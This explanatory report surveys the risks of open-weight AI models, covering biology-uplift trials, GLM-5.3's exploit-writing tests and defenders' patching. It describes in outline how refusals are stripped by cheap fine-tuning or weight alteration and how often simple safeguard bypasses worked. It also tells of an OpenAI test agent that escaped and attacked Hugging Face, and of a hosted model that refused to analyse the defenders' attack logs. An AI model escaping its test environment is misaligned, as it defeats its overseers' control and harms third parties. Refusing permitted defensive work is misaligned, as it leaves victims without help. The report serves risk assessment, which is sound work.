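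With 800 million parameters, this model performed about as well as five separately filtered models, and training it took only as much compute as training one of them. It did clearly better than the filtered models when the researchers hid the labels on half the training data. They scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary training run needed to predict text on the removed subjects equally well, so a lower score means better removal. The modular model scored 0.60 and the filtered models 0.85. With a plain filter, unlabelled virology text gets into the whole model, whereas the virology module seems to absorb much of it. That would be useful in practice because no developer can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

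Much of what helps a small model predict a virology paper is ordinary English, so a score of 0.60 does not mean that 60% of the virology knowledge remains. In tests of models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap on removed subjects widened as model size increased.

To publish such a model safely, a developer would have to delete the sensitive modules from the download. Just switching them off would offer no protection, because anyone could switch them back on. The developer could keep the full version on its own service for approved users. In Anthropic's July statement on open weights, Amodei mentioned this research as a possible way to make open models safer.

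Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable module is still far from a proven safeguard for public weights. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the removed knowledge with only about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than O'Brien's team used, so their results are little evidence of how the method would hold up against a determined attacker. They also did not test whether post-training would spread the knowledge back into the core. Some subjects may be impossible to separate, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge about software flaws. And a model without its virology module is much like a filtered one, so it could presumably still use virology facts from a prompt.

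### Testing the worst case before release

If safeguards may fail, a developer can test what the model could do without them, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing and to become as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

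The threshold was the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model reaches that level in biology if it makes novices meaningfully more able to create known biological threats than they would be without it. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below "High" in both biology and hacking, so the team compared gpt-oss with o3. They also compared it with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, to see whether releasing it would give attackers anything new.

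In OpenAI's four biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the other three. It was usually the best of the open models, though often by a small margin. On further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

On hacking tasks, no version of gpt-oss did better than o3, and neither model broke into any of five simulated networks without hints. The extra training helped very little. The original model never refused these tasks, and it failed mainly because of general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing its time badly and giving up too soon.

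OpenAI did not give the other open models the same extra training, so it probably underestimated them. The true difference between gpt-oss and what attackers already had may therefore have been smaller than the measured one, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss. The claim that gpt-oss was below the High level is less secure, because it rests on OpenAI's own judgement of o3, and the researchers acknowledge that gpt-oss might have performed better with better data or tools. They also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly stronger than the last, could take open models past that level without any single release looking dangerous.

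This kind of test protects people only if the developer is willing to withhold the weights after a bad result. But it measures what matters for an open release much better than a refusal rate does.

### Why few developers do this work

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. Larger models learn more from each example, but developers don't know whether they therefore need stricter filters on their training data. Developers also don't know how to filter well across many languages. A model might work out dangerous facts from harmless documents that a filter lets through. No tested defence reliably stops a modified model from using harmful information that it finds with a search tool. Testers lack a standard way to choose which kinds of tampering to try, and trying them all is impractical.

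Few developers report working on these problems. Casper's team read the documentation for ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. Six mentioned filtering or selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. None mentioned training models to resist tampering, and only OpenAI reported testing a maliciously modified version. Some developers may have done more than they documented. Z.ai published no results on safeguards for GLM-5.2 and no safety framework, which describes how a company will handle dangerous abilities.

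According to Casper and colleagues, companies have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open models. The research is expensive, and at best it produces a model that takes more effort to misuse. A company that filters its data may also lose customers in biology or security, while most of the benefit goes to the public. And if a competitor publishes an equally capable model without the filter, an attacker can download that one instead.

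## How much risk does an open release add, and what does the biological evidence show?

The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights is the risk that the release adds to what already exists. An open-weight model that answers a dangerous question adds little risk if the same person could have got the answer from a search engine or another model. Marginal risk is especially hard to estimate for biological weapons, because the feared attacks are extremely rare but could kill millions. In a large laboratory trial, AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly help novices, but open models have since outperformed those models on general tests.

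### Six steps for estimating added risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing a type of misuse, based on how computer security specialists analyse threats. The table applies these steps to forged festival tickets, using invented numbers.

| Step | Festival example |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, and how? | People use it to forge tickets |
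| Existing risk: what happens without open models? | 1,000 people a year try, and 10% of their tickets look real |
| Existing defences: what stops them now? | Scanners catch 80% of the tickets that look real |
| Evidence of marginal risk: what does the model change? | In tests, 25% of tickets made with the model look real |
| Ease of defence: can people adapt? | The organiser could buy scanners that catch 92% |
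| Uncertainty and assumptions | The number of attempts stays at 1,000 |

The number of people who get in is attempts × share that look real × share that scanners miss:

without the model: 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 20

with the model: 1,000 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 50

The release adds 30 gatecrashers a year, raising the total from 20 to 50. Better scanners would bring it back to 20, but the organiser would have to pay for them, and without the model the same scanners would have cut the total to 8. If another 1,000 people try to get in because forgery is easier, the total with the old scanners is 100.

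The added risk also depends on what the release is compared with. Suppose a closed model with weak filters already helps forgers make 22% of their tickets look real. Then 44 people get in without the open model, which adds only 6 more. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a closed model is safe without checking how well its safeguards work.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six did not show that open models add risk, though that doesn't mean they were wrong. In some cases the added risk is clear. Kapoor and colleagues judged it considerable for sexual images made without the subject's consent. People with little skill can use a fine-tuned open image generator to make pictures of a specific person, and such images had already harmed people. Many of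 these generators run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can stop them from spreading.

The framework does not weigh these harms against the benefits of a release, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### When every release looks harmless

Suppose ten developers in turn publish ticket-forging models, and each model raises the share of convincing tickets by 3 percentage points. Each release adds only 6 gatecrashers compared with the model before it (1,000 × 0.03 × 0.20). After the tenth, the share has risen from 10% to 40%, and 80 people get in instead of 20. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged in their tests of gpt-oss that small increases can add up this way.

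An assessor can avoid this problem by comparing every model with what people could do on a fixed date. But one developer who withholds the tenth model prevents only 6 of the 80 cases. Comparing each model with the previous one is therefore more useful to a company that cannot influence its competitors, while comparing with a fixed date is more useful to a government that could restrict all ten models.

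Tse and colleagues add that a comparison on release day isn't enough to predict how much harm will follow, because people may later fine-tune the model in ways that weaken its safeguards. They recommend explicit triggers for further evaluation. If the model's weights are open, a bad result from a later evaluation is useful only for improving defences and making decisions about later releases.

### Disasters too rare to count

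A festival organiser can count gatecrashers every year. Nobody can do the same for epidemics started by terrorists, so estimates depend heavily on judgement.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives a central estimate of 0.15% for the yearly chance that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic. The estimate rises to 1.0% if AI enables another 10% of science graduates to produce a virus as complex as influenza, AI also helps attackers plan, and nobody takes new precautions. That increase would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, averaged over many years with no attack and a very few with a disaster.

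Even decades of experience would hardly tell these two levels of risk apart. The chance of 20 years without such an epidemic is:

at 0.15% a year: 0.9985²⁰ ≈ 97%

at 1.0% a year: 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

Someone who began by thinking the two levels equally likely would, after 20 quiet years, still give the higher one a probability of 46%.

Righetti's ranges are correspondingly wide: 0.02% to 1.4% for the present risk and 0.15% to 13% for the higher one. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the work and gave similar central estimates, of 0.1% and 0.6%. Their agreement is only modest support because they had the same thin evidence. The estimate also describes only what would follow if AI gave people these abilities, and is not evidence that it has.

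AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should restrict open models only on evidence that meets a minimum level of confidence. This rule is reasonable for harms such as fraud, where a mistake would show up in the statistics and people could respond. For a pandemic, those statistics would come only after the disaster had begun, so the evidence has to come from experiments on the steps that lead up to an attack.

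### The first experiment had no comparison group

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, asked 17 people to pose as terrorists and find out how to obtain a historical pandemic virus. Their knowledge of biology ranged from none to graduate level. They questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the largest open-weight language model of the time. The original almost always refused openly malicious requests. The other version, which a developer had fine-tuned for about $200 to remove its refusals, nearly always tried to help. No participant found all the necessary information in the one to three hours available, though one came close.

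Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however good the models' safeguards were. Their experiment confirmed that removing refusals costs little money, but it can't show how much the model helped, because no comparison group used the internet alone. Kapoor and colleagues scored the paper on their six steps and found that it identified the threat clearly, covered existing defences in part and left out the other four steps.

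Gopal and colleagues had expected this objection, and replied that they never claimed the information was unavailable elsewhere, and that models make it easier to find and understand, which affects what people attempt. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison group to measure how much easier the model made it. One of the researchers later agreed that such a group would have made the study more rigorous, and that the paper did not establish that the open models of 2023 significantly raised the risk from non-experts. They still defended the warning about future models.

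*Propaganda or Science*, an online critique, made a similar complaint about the wider debate after checking every source on biological risk in a policy paper that favoured restricting open models. It found that the best evidence was statements by Anthropic, based on data that outsiders could not see, and that the rest relied on one experiment without a control group. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called for controlled studies under realistic conditions.

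### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, carried out such a study in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

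The main measure, chosen in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

The interval is so wide because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had planned for. They had assumed success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

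Other results are weak evidence of a modest benefit. People with AI succeeded more often at four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Participants with AI also tended to get further through tasks they did not finish. In a statistical model that combined all five tasks, the estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Overall, the results are good evidence that these models did not help novices enormously, but they do not rule out a smaller benefit.

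### Excellent scores, little success at the bench

OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory work in their own specialities. Yet in a real laboratory, novices who could consult it did no better on the trial's main measure than those who could not.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons. Experts wrote the test questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Many participants probably didn't use the models as well as they could have, either. Four in ten never uploaded a photograph of their work. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so encouraging them to use it more might not have helped.

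Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on tasks done entirely on a computer. They compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests the experts took, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time. AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

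Even with AI, the novices got most answers wrong. Their accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, according to *Novice Uplift?*, a commentary on the study, which makes the multiple look less impressive. The two experiments are still consistent with each other, because AI helped a great deal with finding and applying knowledge but much less with practical work.

### Why the result does not settle the question for later models

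The trial tested models available during one summer, and a trial with the models of late 2026 might give a different result. Participants had OpenAI's GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks, and the open models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 now score higher than GPT-5 on Epoch's general index. In biology, open models may have caught up with those in the trial even earlier. The weights of gpt-oss have been public since August 2025, and Wallace and colleagues found that a modified version did about as well as o3 in SecureBio's tests.

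One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), also warns that such experiments may underestimate what models can do in practice, because people take time to learn how to use them and other developers take time to build tools around them. But the trial was easier than real life in other ways. The researchers provided the equipment and materials and simplified some tasks, and participants did not have to set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project. The success rates therefore don't measure the share of novices who could make a virus on their own.

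The trial also left out people with training, so it doesn't measure how much AI helps them. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the risk depends on whom the tools help most. Experts are better able than novices to notice a wrong answer, and they start much closer to success. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes two effects that a trial with novices doesn't measure: AI agents can now run some specialised biological design tools by themselves, which lets more people use those tools, and experts can use agents to test many more designs than before.

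Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict the trial's outcome. The median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%. The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. After they learned the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They put it at 0.7% if a later trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. Most of them evidently thought practical skill affects the risk but is only part of it.

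More trials would help, but they are slow. This one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR's writer proposes running such trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between. This assumes that a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after a worrying trial result, which the writer acknowledges isn't possible for releases that cannot be reversed. A developer of open weights would need the trial results before publishing, and some publish within days of finishing a model.

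### Developers act before the evidence is complete

Anthropic has added safeguards without waiting for a trial to show that its models are dangerous. In May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a level of biological risk that required them, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as able to help with making known chemical or biological weapons, but not new ones. It found it much less clear that another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, could not help with new ones. The biodefence newsletter *Five Things* (2026) quotes the company's conclusion that the version of Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September the company released the next version, with extra safeguards on the general-use model that block some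 biological tasks (Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)).

These decisions are weaker evidence than a controlled trial. Treating a model as past a threshold is a precaution, which a company may take because its tests can no longer show that the model is safe. But the judgement that Mythos 5 would help capable groups goes further than a precaution. It doesn't contradict the result of Hong and colleagues' trial, which studied novices.

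Better safeguards on closed models also raise the marginal risk of open ones. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models, despite their safeguards. Compared with closed models like those, an open model of equal ability adds little risk. If the extra safeguards on newer closed models work well, an open model of the same ability would give attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere. Filtering dangerous biology out of the open model's training data might reduce this added risk, but researchers have shown this only in small models.

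### Does attack outpace defence in biology?

Supporters of open weights often argue that wide access helps defenders at least as much as attackers. Amodei disputes this for biology in Anthropic's July 2026 statement. He fears that capable enough models could help people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons using widely available materials. Defending against such weapons would take years even in the best case, he argues, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines.

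The asymmetry comes largely from work that a language model can't do. An AI system might design a vaccine in days, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of patients. A virus spreads without anyone organising its distribution. So even if attackers and defenders have the same model, it may save the attackers a larger share of their total time.

The usual reply is that information was never the main obstacle. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and other people can interfere at each point. AI Frontiers gives the example of synthetic biology suppliers, which can control what they sell and to whom. It concluded in August 2025 that the best models gave attackers only a negligible advantage. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 94% of the participants failed to complete the core tasks even with a fully equipped laboratory and all the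 materials, which supports the point about skill.

Amodei's argument is mainly about how much harm a successful attack would do, while the reply is about how often attacks would succeed, so both can be right. In Kapoor and colleagues' terms, ease of defence is low for biology, but so is the existing risk, because so few people have both the skill and the intent to attack. Righetti's model assumes that fewer than one in a million biologists with a doctorate and laboratory experience would try to make a virus for an attack in a given year.

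The reply is strongest for novices using the models of 2025 and weaker for trained people, who already have the practical skill. Gopal and colleagues cite an estimate that as many as 30,000 researchers could assemble an influenza virus. The world has been safe from them mainly because hardly any want to do harm. A better model doesn't change that, but it might help the few who do with planning or design. Lack of practical skill could also become less of an obstacle for novices if AI gets better at coaching people from photographs and video, or if automated laboratories take over the manual work.

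The pre-release testing Amodei wants can't measure how many people would attempt an attack, or how well suppliers and the police would stop them. Unlike a provider's filters, controls on materials still work after a developer has published the weights. They protect against attackers using any model or none, as long as every important supplier applies them.

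## What do open weights change for computer attack and defence?

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use to break in, and an exploit is code that does so. Few people can write exploits for well-defended software such as browsers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could write such exploits by itself, and gave access only to vetted defenders. At the end of August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities. Anyone with the hardware can now run such a model privately, to attack other people's systems or to find vulnerabilities in their own. Which use matters more depends largely on how quickly people install fixes.

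### How good is GLM-5.3 at building attacks?

Several testers used ExploitBench, the set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3. The model made 410 attempts, ten per flaw, and 50 of them produced a complete exploit, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article on the blog of the hosting company Donweb. Japan's AI Safety Institute and the security company Irregular ran their own tests in the following weeks:

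| Tester | Task | GLM-5.3 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ExploitBench, 410 attempts | 50 complete exploits | Mythos Preview 56 |
| Anthropic | 100 tasks based on open-source software | Full control of the program in 4% of attempts | Mythos Preview 6%; Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 none |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | ExploitBench, one attempt per flaw | Top level on 8 of 41 flaws | Opus 4.8 on 1; GLM-5.2 on none |
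| Irregular | 13 simulated attacks with several stages | Completed 3 at least once | GPT-6 Astra 9 of 10, on a different test |

The Japanese test initially ranked the two GLM models the other way round. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) ("China's open AI GLM-5.3 has more than twice its predecessor's ability to write attack code") reports that GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16 in the first run, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80. According to the logs, GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute then changed three settings that control how the test software handles the model's written reasoning, and GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2's to 3.37. Opus 4.8's score of 5.22 dates from before the change, so GLM-5.3's lead over GLM-5.2 is more certain than its lead over Opus.

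ExploitBench is an imperfect measure of danger because its attacks run against the JavaScript software alone, without the other protections of a real browser, and because a model may have read about the flaws in training. Anthropic's researchers therefore had an expert work with GLM-5.3 for a day, which took less than an hour of the expert's attention. The model found several unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. It could not have memorised flaws that were still unknown, but this was a single trial with a skilled person in charge. Anthropic says it reported the flaws to the browser's developer.

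Breaking into a whole network is a longer task. In Irregular's scenarios, which drew on real incidents, GLM-5.3 had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on each other and recover when one failed. It completed three scenarios at least once each, which Pogorelec reports was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. This is little evidence of how reliably GLM-5.3 could repeat them.

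In its own assessment, published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and put it around four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). GLM-5.3 averaged about 9.8 points on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, higher than the Japanese figure partly because CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each flaw.

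### Has it caught up with Mythos Preview?

Mythos Preview succeeded 56 times on ExploitBench and GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times. If every attempt were independent, then:

difference = 56/410 − 50/410 = 13.7% − 12.2% ≈ 1.5 percentage points

standard error = √(0.137 × 0.863/410 + 0.122 × 0.878/410) ≈ 2.3 percentage points

Two equally able models would show a gap at least this large more than half the time. But the attempts are not independent, because ten attempts at one flaw tend to succeed or fail together. If all ten always agreed, each model would have only 41 independent results, and the standard error would grow by a factor of √10, to 7.4 points. Testing both models on the same flaws removes some of that extra uncertainty, but nobody can work out how much without the results for each flaw.

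So six successes are no evidence that Mythos Preview is better, but they don't prove that the two models are equal either. Even the simple calculation allows a true lead of about 6 percentage points, which would make Mythos Preview's success rate about 1.5 times GLM-5.3's.

GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview, a closed model from April, but by then Mythos Preview was no longer the strongest model. In July, the best models that UK AISI and CAISI tested completed attacks on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while GLM-5.3 averaged five per round, with 50 successes in ten rounds. The testing conditions differed, but probably not by enough to explain a fourfold gap.

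### How well do its safeguards hold?

According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. The downloaded model retains that training but does not include the screening and monitoring systems.

Fasano and colleagues tried three simple ways around the safeguards on Z.ai's model in simulated attacks, and these worked 64%, 92% and 100% of the time. None worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The method that worked every time involves altering the weights, which Anthropic's customers can't do, so this part of the comparison reflects the form of release more than the quality of Z.ai's training. The alteration cost Anthropic about $4,400 in computing on its first try and cut refusals on three standard tests from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, with almost no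 loss of ability. Other people had published similar versions within days of the release, so an attacker wouldn't need to spend that money.

The simulation measured how often GLM-5.3 went along with an attack. It did not execute any code, so it can't show whether the attack would have worked. Many attackers may not need to bypass refusals, because the official version refused none of the 13 scenarios in Irregular's tests.

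### Have attackers used it?

On 6 October Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, argued that the fears had been exaggerated. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month, and nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. He concluded that a leak of Mythos Preview's weights in April would have led to more incidents, but the world would have been "more or less fine". He also pointed out that most of the publicly documented attacks using AI involved closed models.

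The last point is weak evidence, because only a provider that runs the model can watch for misuse, and victims can seldom tell from their records which model wrote the intruder's code. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* gives two examples of agents carrying out much of an attack, both from Anthropic's reports on misuse of its own service.

Suppose attackers use closed models in 100 break-ins and open models in another 100, and investigators identify the model in 40 of the first group and 2 of the second. The public record would show 20 times as many cases with closed models, though attackers used both equally often. Some attacks with open models do come to light. Japan's AI Safety Institute mentions a report of attackers who put an open-weight model on hijacked cloud computers, where the computers' owner could presumably find it.

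Lambert's argument is stronger against the most alarming predictions, because people would notice widespread failures of banks or hospitals even if they couldn't identify the model responsible. It is much weaker against predictions of a gradual rise in ordinary break-ins, and a month is a short time for criminals to build new tools.

Then, in what some people called "Black October", researchers disclosed many critical flaws, including some in GitLab, a service for storing code, and one nicknamed PHP2Shell in PHP, a language that runs many websites. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely stood by the earlier argument but was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. Lambert now expected an expensive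 change in how the whole industry works with software.

Lambert doesn't link any of these events to an open model. A wave of disclosures could also result from defenders finding old flaws faster. The theft is a poor indicator too, because cryptocurrency exchanges have suffered large thefts for years. In an October update listed in the notes to Lambert's podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026), the analyst John Hultquist said that the PHP flaw "hasn't caused a disaster yet". The events of October make a general rise in AI-assisted attacks more plausible, but we can't tell from them how much of any such rise open weights caused.

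### What have defenders gained?

Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 on real software and found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, including 1,097 of medium to high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Some had been there for about 40 years. Z.ai launched the model together with OpenVuln, a service that scans code for such flaws (*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*, 2026).

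The count comes from Z.ai, which sells the service, and a possible flaw takes work to confirm. In the paper that introduced CyberGym, a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, people checked 759 crashes and confirmed only 9 new flaws, or about one for every 84 crashes. *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the firm noze, cites this result. Z.ai's figure may have had more checking than a raw list of crashes, but reports can easily overwhelm the volunteers who maintain a small project. Attackers have less of this problem, because a working exploit is enough to confirm a flaw.

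Open models also help defenders who are not in closed developers' access programmes. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for vetted defenders, has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, but most small security teams and open-source developers are not in it. Z.ai argues that they should have such tools too. Before GLM-5.3 was released, the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models for security work, at roughly half the running cost, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

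### The Hugging Face incident

The clearest case of an open model helping with defence came in July 2026. While OpenAI was testing one of its systems, an agent got out of control and attacked Hugging Face, taking tens of thousands of automated actions and gaining access to some datasets and credentials. Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs with a commercially hosted model, which refused on safety grounds. Hugging Face staff then analysed them with the open-weights model GLM-5.2 on their own computers, as SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) and others reported.

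In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng, founder of the online education company DeepLearning.AI, says he believes that open weights make computer defence easier and so increase safety. He drew this conclusion because a closed model had launched the attack, the guardrails on closed models had hindered the defence, and an open model without such strict guardrails had helped. Ng compares AI models to hammers, whose effects depend more on responsible use than on how safely they are made.

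The refusal supports Ng's view. Attack logs are full of the commands and code that a filter is designed to block, so defenders will keep running into this problem. A provider can exempt people it has vetted, but a company under attack may not have time to apply. Hugging Face also benefited from keeping the logs in-house, since they contained credentials it did not want to send to anyone else.

The attack itself is weaker evidence about open and closed weights. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames the recent failures at AI companies on faulty test environments that years-old security standards could have prevented. An open model in the same environment might have escaped too. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it answers questions about attacks without checking who is asking, and this makes it just as useful to an intruder.

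Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, calls this overstated. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and Z.ai, which makes them, have money at stake, as do Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell access to closed models.

### When does equal access favour defence?

If attackers and defenders have the same model, defenders have some advantages. A developer can search a program for flaws before releasing it, has the full source code and can test it openly. One fix can protect every user, and each flaw fixed is one fewer for attackers to find. An attacker also usually needs several things to go right. For instance, to use the Firefox exploit that Epoch AI's researchers built with GLM-5.3, an attacker would have to get people to visit a particular web page.

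But a fix protects only the computers that have installed it, and attackers can use it to find the flaw. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a fix before the update containing it reaches users. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Fixes to closed software can be exploited too. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built 8 exploits from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is private, and that these exploits gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. For Firefox, it succeeded with 8 of 18 fixes.

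A simple calculation shows how much the speed of attack matters. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable computers install a fix every h days. The share still exposed after t days is:

exposed = 0.5^(t/h)

If half of the remaining computers install the fix every 10 days (h = 10), an attacker who needs 30 days to build an exploit finds 0.5³, or 12.5%, of the computers still exposed. An attacker who needs one day finds 93%. To reduce that to 12.5%, half of the remaining computers would have to install the fix every eight hours. Few organisations can update that quickly, because they need to check that an update won't break anything.

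AI can speed up much of the defenders' work but not all of it. In *a year to fix security*, jyn argues that frontier models can already find and fix flaws faster than people can, and that deploying the fixes is the hard part. Browsers and phones can update themselves. Security cameras, door-entry systems and heating controls often can't, and their owners may not know how many they have. Gallagher, a specialist quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert*, expects cheap open-weight attack tools to do the most damage to these devices. For a device that nobody updates, h is infinite, and better tools for finding flaws help only the attacker.

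Equal access therefore probably favours defence for software whose developers find flaws early and whose users update automatically, but it favours attack for old equipment. Most company networks fall between the two, and the outcome for them depends on whether patching speeds up as much as exploit-building has. Even where defenders eventually gain the advantage, the years they spend fixing decades of old flaws could be the most dangerous.

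### How the capability gap buys time

Open models trail closed ones by months, which gives defenders a head start if closed developers let them use a new ability before attackers can. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, so defenders had nearly five months to find flaws, write fixes and get people to install them. A flaw that took two months to find and two more to fix left only a few weeks for installation. The count of 10,000 vulnerabilities found through Glasswing therefore measures how well defenders used the first part of that time, but is little help in judging how many computers were safe by the end.

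UK AISI found that open models were less far behind closed models in cyber ability in mid-2026 than in 2025. If the gap keeps shrinking, defenders will have less time to do the same work before attackers have open models with the same abilities. This head start also helps less if attackers can get around closed models' safeguards or steal their weights in the meantime.

It also protects some people better than others. A large software company inside a vetted programme gets the full five months. A volunteer outside the programme who maintains a small but widely used piece of software may get a comparable tool only when the open weights come out, on the same day as the attackers.

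## Who gains power when weights are released?

A closed developer decides who may use its best models, on what terms and at what price. It gives up much of that power when it publishes the weights, but companies, governments and campaigners disagree about who gains it. The disagreement became a public dispute in July 2026, after reports that American officials were considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

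### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft organised an open letter to head off such restrictions. Twenty-five companies signed the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July, and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing at first. OpenAI and Google joined within days.

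The signatories make four main arguments:

- Companies, universities and public bodies can build on a published model without training one themselves or paying frontier prices for simple tasks.
- When many firms can adapt and host advanced models, they compete on chips, cloud services and applications too, which lowers prices and spreads the gains.
- Customers who run a model themselves control their own data and don't get locked into one supplier.
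- If everyone relies on a few closed models, each is a single point of failure, and a critical technology stays in the hands of a few providers.

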